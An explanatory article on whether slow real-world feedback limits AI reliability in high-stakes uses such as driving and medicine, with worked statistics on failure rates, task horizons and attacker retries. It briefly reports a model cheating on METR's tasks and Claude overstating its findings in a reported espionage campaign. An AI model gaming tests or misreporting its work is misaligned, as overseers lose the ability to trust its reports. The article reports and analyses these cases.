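# Slow Real-World Feedback as a Limit on AI in High-Stakes Uses

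## What the claim says and what must be told apart

Slow real-world feedback is a proposed limit on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) can become dependable in work where mistakes are costly, such as driving or medicine. Defenders of the idea argue that a system has to meet real situations and fail in some of them before its makers can correct it, and that nobody can speed this up much without putting people at risk. Their main example is self-driving cars. The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay also makes a broader argument, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and predicting that its effects will arrive over decades. One can accept the claim about feedback without accepting the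 rest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, rejects the essay's conclusion but grants that capability and reliability differ and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

### The feedback loop and the AlphaZero contrast

A feedback loop is the cycle of using a system, observing the outcomes, improving the system and using it again. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars, better technology allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the technology. They see a similar loop in AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before.

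AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but it played tens of millions of games in that time. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program started from random moves, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of chess games at about 20 million after four hours and 44 million after nine. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, according to The Register's *Checkmate* (2017). That works out at roughly a thousand games per chip per hour. A later version took 13 days to train for Go, VentureBeat reported.

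AlphaZero learned from a vast amount of experience, which was easy to generate because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator of chess and a lost game hurts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore limit their claim to applications that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. An application can meet one condition without the other. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, Narayanan treats the difficulty of collecting data and the consequences of errors as related but distinct. He thinks the consequences of errors explain why AI tools that research and write reports have proved more useful than agents that shop on the web, because shopping agents spend someone's money while the report tools only produce text.

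### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually measure it with tests. Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly in real use. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) succeeds on nine attempts in ten, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, which shows capability, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to building useful agents.

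To measure reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service cases. They ran each task five times, and also tried reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. The newest models improved on some components of that score, judging their own chances of success better and breaking fewer rules, but models that could solve a task still often failed it on another run.

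The score Rabanser and colleagues use differs somewhat from reliability as defined above. To measure consistency, they compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always fails a task therefore scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds. They chose this formula to keep reliability separate from capability, but it means a model could master many new tasks and gain nothing on this component. The tests are good evidence that capability and reliability can change separately, but they involved no real customers, so they provide no evidence on whether experience in real use would close the gap.

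### How long the loop takes

Exposure is the amount of real use in which failures could have occurred and someone could have observed them. The unit is miles or hours for a car and cases for a medical system. Dividing failures by exposure gives the failure rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles. Developers need a lot of exposure because many kinds of situation, known as the long tail, are each rare but together cause a large share of failures.

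Narayanan and Kapoor offer no formula, but a simple sum expresses their argument:

T = Σ (Eᵢ / Uᵢ + Wᵢ)

T is the total time. For each stage i, Eᵢ is the exposure the stage needs, Uᵢ is the amount of use per month that regulators, customers or a cautious developer will allow, and Wᵢ is the wait while outcomes come in and engineers make repairs. For AlphaZero's first four hours of chess, E was 20 million games, U was about 5 million games an hour, and W was close to zero because each game's result is known as soon as it ends.

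In an invented case, a company builds a system that sets drug doses in hospitals, and the system needs about 1.1 million cases to become reliable. The hospitals allow 1,000 cases a month at first. Each stage lasts a year, with ten months of use and two months of waiting and repair. If a stage goes well, the hospitals multiply the monthly limit by a fixed factor.

| Growth allowed after each stage | Cases gathered, stage by stage | Time needed |
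|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10,000; 100,000; 1,000,000 | 3 years |
| Threefold | 10,000; 30,000; 90,000; 270,000; 810,000 | 5 years |
| Twofold | 10,000; 20,000; 40,000; and so on up to 640,000 | 7 years |
| None | 10,000 every year | 110 years |

The permitted growth matters more here than one might expect, and the amount of experience required matters less. With twofold growth, a system that could learn from a tenth of the cases would still need four years, down from seven. A longer wait is harder to offset because it lengthens every stage. If a wrong dose did its harm only after a year, W would rise from two months to twelve, and the seven stages would take nearly thirteen years. In real projects, stages overlap, and nobody knows E in advance because each newly discovered kind of failure may raise it.

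### Limits on learning, proof and permission

A two-decade delay could have any of three causes, and the argument from self-driving cars does not separate them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop that gives a system data to learn from, but they attribute its slowness to safety, which concerns what people will allow.

The limit on learning is that the system lacks the experience it needs to perform well. Narayanan told Cotra that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write code for them by hand, but that this learning "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". One reason, according to the essay, is that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, and nobody has written it down in a form that a model could learn from passively. The loop may then have to run separately in each sector, or even in each organisation, and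 privacy concerns limit how much they can share of what they learn.

The limit on proof is that nobody can show the system is reliable, even if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that testers find it harder to anticipate every condition a model will meet as the model gets more complex. Their example is Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which did far worse in hospitals than in internal validation. A former senior safety adviser at the US highway safety agency made a similar case about cars in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Mistakes in a car's software stay hidden until some situation exposes them, and the adviser concluded that testing must be done partly in simulation but mostly in the real world.

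The limit on permission is that society will not allow faster scaling, whatever the developer has learned or shown. Cotra describes it as people's reluctance to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably will not allow rapid scaling, *and should not*, where knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. The claim that they should not is a value judgement, which an advance in engineering would not by itself refute.

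In the calculation, learning and proof both require exposure. The same miles can often serve for both, so whichever needs more exposure sets E. Permission sets U. A remedy for one limit may therefore do nothing for another. A car that had learned to drive well after twenty hours on the road would still need a long record to show how rarely it causes fatal crashes. Even with that record, it might still be waiting for a licence.

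AI can also be permitted in a high-stakes use before it has been shown to be reliable there. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of adoption. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this picture in a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures measure different things, and it is hard to say which better reflects risky use. But in both cases a doctor can review the answer before it affects the patient. Rabanser and colleagues describe such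 a reviewer as a backstop, which an unattended system lacks, so neither figure is much evidence of whether hospitals would let a system treat patients alone.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that no system can become reliable in a high-stakes domain without real experience. The weak form is that a developer can do without real experience, but the work will then be slower or riskier. A single system that became reliable through simulation or general training alone would refute the strong form. Testing the weak form would require comparing the time, cost and accidents of developers who relied on real use with those of developers who did not.

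In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan comes close to the strong form of the claim, writing that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing". In his exchange with Cotra he takes the weak form, saying only that learning will "often" need real organisations. He also names findings that would count against him: truly convincing simulations, or significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan replied that it would be "super convincing", since he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long, but that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable at the time.

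Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology adds that their thesis does not depend on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. They argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is plausible for permission and largely for proof, but much less so for learning, because the amount of experience a system needs depends partly on how it is built. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

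### The main replies

Critics have four main replies, and each would change a different part of the sum.

- Simulation: Cotra raises the possibility that companies could train systems mostly in simulated environments, where a crash injures nobody and safety no longer restricts the amount of practice.
- Larger fleets: more copies of a system in use would gather exposure faster, and the nearest thing to this argument comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members point to the few hundred million conversations that ChatGPT has each day.
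- General pretraining: Cotra asks whether skills from games, code and other domains with plentiful data might transfer to domains where data is scarce, so that broad training before a system is adapted to a particular task would leave less to learn on the job.
- More sample-efficient learning: the AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and sees no reason why future AI systems should need more.

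The teenager is a good counterexample to any fixed law about how much practice driving requires. But driving "passably" is a capability, and a driving test does not establish a failure rate. The teenager has also spent about sixteen years seeing and moving around, so the example supports pretraining at least as much as efficient learning. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this reply in their essay. They doubt that any single breakthrough would make learning efficient in every context, and note that language models can already learn a limited set of tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

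## Deciding how often a system may fail, in beneficial and in harmful use

The amount of experience a system needs depends on how reliable it has to be, and that depends on what its failures cost. Suppose a hospital lets a system work unattended. The system succeeds with probability p, each success is worth b, and each failure costs L. On average the hospital gains pb and loses (1 − p)L per case, so using the system pays only when

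p > L / (L + b)

If a failure does as much harm as 99 successes do good (L = 99b), the system must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using. At 98%, the hospital loses about b per case on average, and at 99.5% it gains about half of b. For a film recommendation, where a bad suggestion might do no more harm than a good one does good, any success rate above 50% is enough.

A system can be useful at a higher failure rate if someone reviews its answers. Suppose a doctor checks every answer, catches every error and costs 0.2b per case. A system with a 90% success rate then brings in 0.7b per case, whereas without the doctor it would lose 9b. The doctor is worth paying until the failure rate drops below 0.2b/99b, or about 1 in 500, when the losses she prevents become smaller than her fee. The target for removing her is therefore about five times as strict as the break-even target, and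 a system can be useful as an assistant long before it is fit to work alone.

L is an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If 999 failures in 1,000 each cause a loss of b and the other causes a loss of 50,000b, L is about 51b, almost all of it from that one failure. The hospital then needs to know how often such failures happen, and showing that they are very rare takes a great many cases. The break-even point also depends on who bears the loss. When L is 99b, a company that bears only a tenth of it, while customers or bystanders bear the rest, breaks even at a success rate of about 91%. The company therefore has an incentive to release the system too early, which is one reason for liability law and licensing.

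### Compounding errors and task horizons

A long task gives a system more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If the system with 99% accuracy per step noticed and repaired nine in ten of its own mistakes, it would complete the task about 90% of the time.

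METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit, times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed four times in five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives values for both horizons from the data file that METR had online in October 2026.

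| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

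Which model is best can depend on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but nearly the same 80% horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a much shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. The margins of error are wide, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

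METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending its curve gives a rough estimate of about three and a half minutes for Mythos Preview, compared with 17 hours at 50%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for them than two-minute tasks, so a slight change in the required success rate in that range could move the estimate from two minutes to half an hour.

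The gap may amount to a delay. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects higher rates to follow. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same for tests of hacking skills. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every eight months at both rates. Progress has since sped up, and Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for METR's tasks. At that pace, models would manage Mythos Preview's 17-hour tasks 80% of the time after ten or eleven months, and 99% of the time after nearly three years. But this assumes that the trend continues, and it covers only software tasks that a program can score, where developers get feedback quickly.

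AISI focuses on the 80% level. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under a limit on how much text the model could process. METR, using its own set of tasks, had estimated that the same model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. More recently, Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, but the results show that a model can be consistent on some long tasks even when its average success rate on such tasks is much lower.

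Horizons look shorter in real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon for such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the difference from METR's results arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might need a tenth of the time. Even so, somebody who set a target from METR's chart alone would probably expect too much.

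A target also needs a definition of failure. METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In high-stakes use, a failure that looks like a success can be worse than an obvious one because nobody knows to correct it.

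### When a user can afford to fail

Someone who can try again, and does not bear the cost of failure, needs much less reliability. L is close to zero for such a person, and so is the break-even threshold. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, a thief who needs it to succeed at least once in ten attempts has about a 97% chance. A hospital that needs the same system to get ten cases right in a row has a chance of about six in a million. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. The hospital would need this kind of score, while the relevant score for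 the thief would be the share of questions answered correctly at least once.

If a system needs years of real use to become reliable, beneficial applications that depend on reliability will have to wait, while some harmful ones can start as soon as the system is capable. Slow feedback would then do little to protect against misuse.

AISI's tests of simulated network attacks in 2026 are among the best evidence that AI has reached this stage in hacking. One simulation requires 32 steps to take over a small corporate network. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the steps were independent, a 30% chance of finishing all 32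 would require only about 96% success at each, and an agent that can repeat a failed step needs less.

The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A failed run therefore had no consequences for the model, which is an assumption of the asymmetry argument. AISI draws no conclusion about how well the models would do against defended systems in real use.

Tries may also be less independent than the formula requires. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that ten tries would almost always be enough. But ten tries would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, because more tries don't help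 with the ones it always fails. An attacker can get around this by switching to another organisation, unless he wants a particular secret.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a report on a real campaign. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. But Claude overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check its claims.

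The account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders cannot easily check it. If it is accurate, the group achieved something despite a success rate that no hospital would accept. With a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each of thirty organisations, an attacker would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The errors still matter, because an attacker gains from a successful try only if he can tell it from a failure, and the retry formula leaves this out.

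### Detection, slow physical work and defence

Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts, a risk that the retry formula also ignores. Suppose defenders detect each failed try with probability d, and detection ends the attempt. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise he gets another try only if nobody noticed the failure, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and he is then back where he started. So his chance of eventual success, P, satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives

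P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance of detecting a failed try | Eventual success when p = 0.3 | Eventual success when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 90% | 32% | 63% |

Detection makes reliability valuable to an attacker again. If nobody is watching, a rise in p from 0.3 to 0.6 only saves him time, but if defenders notice half of his failures, the same rise increases his chance of success from 46% to 75%. Even this partial detection limits the benefit of retrying, since an attacker with p = 0.3 does only moderately better with unlimited tries than with one. The formula overstates the defenders' advantage because it assumes that detection is final, whereas an attacker can open new accounts, move to another target and adapt to the defence that caught him. AISI's results also don't provide a value for d, though the institute plans to add active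 defences to its simulations.

Retrying is also much less useful when each try takes days of skilled physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.759).

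Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, yet about 94% in each group did not finish. Some of the difficulty was manual skill, which a chatbot's descriptions cannot supply. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required specialised analysis, and novices would have had trouble spotting the errors.

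AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. They afterwards fitted a statistical model, which estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

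Other evidence points to a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also said novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference from the trial. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by late 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of what novices could do with current models.

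Defenders can also retry, in some ways more easily than attackers. A company can run an AI system on its own software as often as it likes, with full access to the code and no risk of being stopped. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities.

An attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender may have to find them all. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and each search has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. After ten searches, the defender has a 97% chance of having found any particular flaw but only a 24% chance of having found all 50. After twenty searches, the chance of having found all 50 is 96%. Repeated searches can therefore make up for the attacker's advantage if the defender starts early enough and the searches do not all miss the same flaws. Repairs are harder to retry, since a faulty update can shut down a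 hospital or a power station. A system that installs updates unattended therefore has to meet the same break-even target as any other high-stakes use.

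## Calculating how much experience would prove a low failure rate

After setting a target, a hospital or regulator needs evidence that a system meets it. The simplest test is to use the system for a long time and see whether it fails at all. Suppose a car causes a death with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

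To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a tester needs a run so long that a car with a rate of exactly r would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = ln 20 / r, or about

n = 3/r

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a hospital needs about 300 cases in a row without a failure to show that a system fails in fewer than one case in 100. Showing that disasters happen in fewer than one case in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a disaster.

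"95% confidence" means that a car no better than the target would pass at most one time in 20, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe. The test also fails many cars that beat the target. A car with half the target rate has only a 22% chance of finishing 3/r miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows one death requires about 4.7/r miles.

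### The RAND calculations

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving project had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo and has since driven much further.

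A large fleet will eventually cause a death, so they also calculate how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If x people die, chance makes that count vary by about √x, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths, which would take the imagined fleet about 400 years.

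The third calculation supposes that the cars really are safer than human drivers and asks how far they must drive to prove it. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' rate, the distance is

n = λ(z₁ + z₂)² / (H − λ)²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and z₂ depends on the required chance of recognising cars that are safer. For cars that are 20% safer, a test with a 50% chance of detecting the improvement (z₂ = 0) takes about 5 billion miles, and one with an 80% chance (z₂ = 0.842) takes about 11 billion. Both figures are cited as RAND's answer. The journal version, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), leaves both unchanged but adds the caveat that developers will probably improve their cars during a test that lasts years, and may then need still more miles because the technology has changed.

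| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

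The distance grows quickly as the cars' advantage shrinks. Cars only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to prove it.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that these models use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method, Young concludes that millions of miles are enough in the United States and China, though Sweden's safer roads raise the figure to 1.9 billion. The criticism is sound, but correcting the approximation can lengthen the test. For cars 90% safer than human drivers, the formula above gives about 70 million miles, but even a perfect car needs 275 million to pass the failure-free test. Most of the gap between Young's millions and RAND's billions probably comes from the kind of car being tested. Young's method is for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, whereas RAND's 11 billion miles are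 for a car only modestly better than human drivers.

Another objection is that the 400-year figure assumes too small a fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a fleet that large would already be in public use, and Kalra and Paddock were asking whether companies could prove safety before release.

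### What the calculations assume

All these figures assume that the car and its driving conditions stay the same and that each mile is an independent trial. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

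A software update breaks the first assumption, so a strict tester would start counting again after each one. Moving to new roads breaks the second, because a record from dry suburban streets is weak evidence about icy mountain passes. No general formula converts a safety record from one setting to another.

Failures are not independent when they come in clusters. If a faulty map affects a whole fleet on one day, ten crashes may provide little more information than one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list this kind of dependence among the main difficulties with field records. If clustering triples the variance in the number of deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% requires 288 deaths instead of 96, and about 26 billion miles.

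The human benchmark is also uncertain. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock treat the benchmark as exactly known but note that allowing for this uncertainty would increase the mileage required.

### Older results for software

Software engineers faced the same problem long before self-driving cars. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

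In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

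They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

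Systems that act rarely are an exception if testers can run them much faster than in real use. If a system handles only one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a testing time of 1.3 years. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight controller, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. The tester also has to find out whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

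### Counting evidence from before the test

The failure-free test is based only on the miles driven, but a company also has design reviews, component tests and the record of similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the road test. An assessor states how probable she thinks each failure rate is, and revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

Few people could honestly state a full set of probabilities for failure rates near one in 100 million. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as that the assessor is 90% sure the rate is below some level. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) began with a simple case of this kind, in which an expert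 makes a claim and states her confidence in it.

For example, let r be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and suppose that before any driving the assessor has confidence θ that the car's rate is no more than r/10. In the worst case consistent with this, the car has a rate of exactly r/10 with probability θ. Otherwise its rate is just above r, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

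θe^(−rn/10) / [θe^(−rn/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / 0.9r

| Confidence before the test that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can therefore replace most of the road test, but an assessor who begins with even odds needs no fewer miles than the 275 million of the failure-free test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since 95% is now the probability that the car meets the target. The 90% is difficult to justify. Strigini, in the exchange with Jones, says that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have beforehand. In the aviation example that he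 and Littlewood studied, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to what engineers could already claim.

A single death would also reduce the assessor's conservative confidence to zero. She set only an upper limit on the rate, so in the worst case her 90% might rest entirely on the possibility that the car never kills anyone, which a death would rule out. She can avoid this by also stating the lowest rate she considers realistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set such limits for a system that decides whether a car is in danger. They found that if the records show when the system failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

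### The long tail

Developers also need exposure to make a system reliable in the first place. Suppose that a car can fail in N kinds of situation, that situation i comes up at a rate of rᵢ per mile, and that engineers permanently fix each kind the first time they see it. After t miles, the chance that situation i has not yet come up is e^(−rᵢt), so the expected failure rate that remains is

Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

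Common problems disappear early because the cars soon meet them. Extremely rare ones remain but add little to the total. The most troublesome at any moment are those with a rate of about 1/t, which are frequent enough to matter but rare enough to have escaped notice so far. No term in the sum can exceed its value at that rate, 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. The whole sum therefore cannot exceed

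N/(et)

Two software safety researchers, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, derived a bound on the failure rate using the number of faults, without needing each fault's individual rate. With 1,000 faults, the bound guarantees a failure rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles after about 34 billion miles. Most systems would do better, because the bound assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate at the moment of measurement.

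How much better depends on how the rates are distributed. Two cars could both start with about 1.6 failures per 1,000 miles. The first has 1,000 equally common kinds of failure. The second has an unlimited number of kinds. Its most common kind occurs once in 1,000 miles, the second most common a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and so on. For the second car, the sum is about ½√(πr₁/t), where r₁ is the rate of the most common kind.

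| Miles driven | Failures per 100 million miles, equally common kinds | Failures per 100 million miles, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| 1 million | 32,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 890 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 280 |
| 10 billion | practically 0 | 28 |

The long-tailed car improves faster at first, because a few common problems cause most of its failures. After that, each tenfold reduction in its failure rate takes a hundred times as many miles. Reaching one failure per 100 million miles would take nearly 8 trillion miles of driving, more than twice as far as all Americans drive in a year. A developer who extrapolated from the first million miles would badly underestimate how many more were needed.

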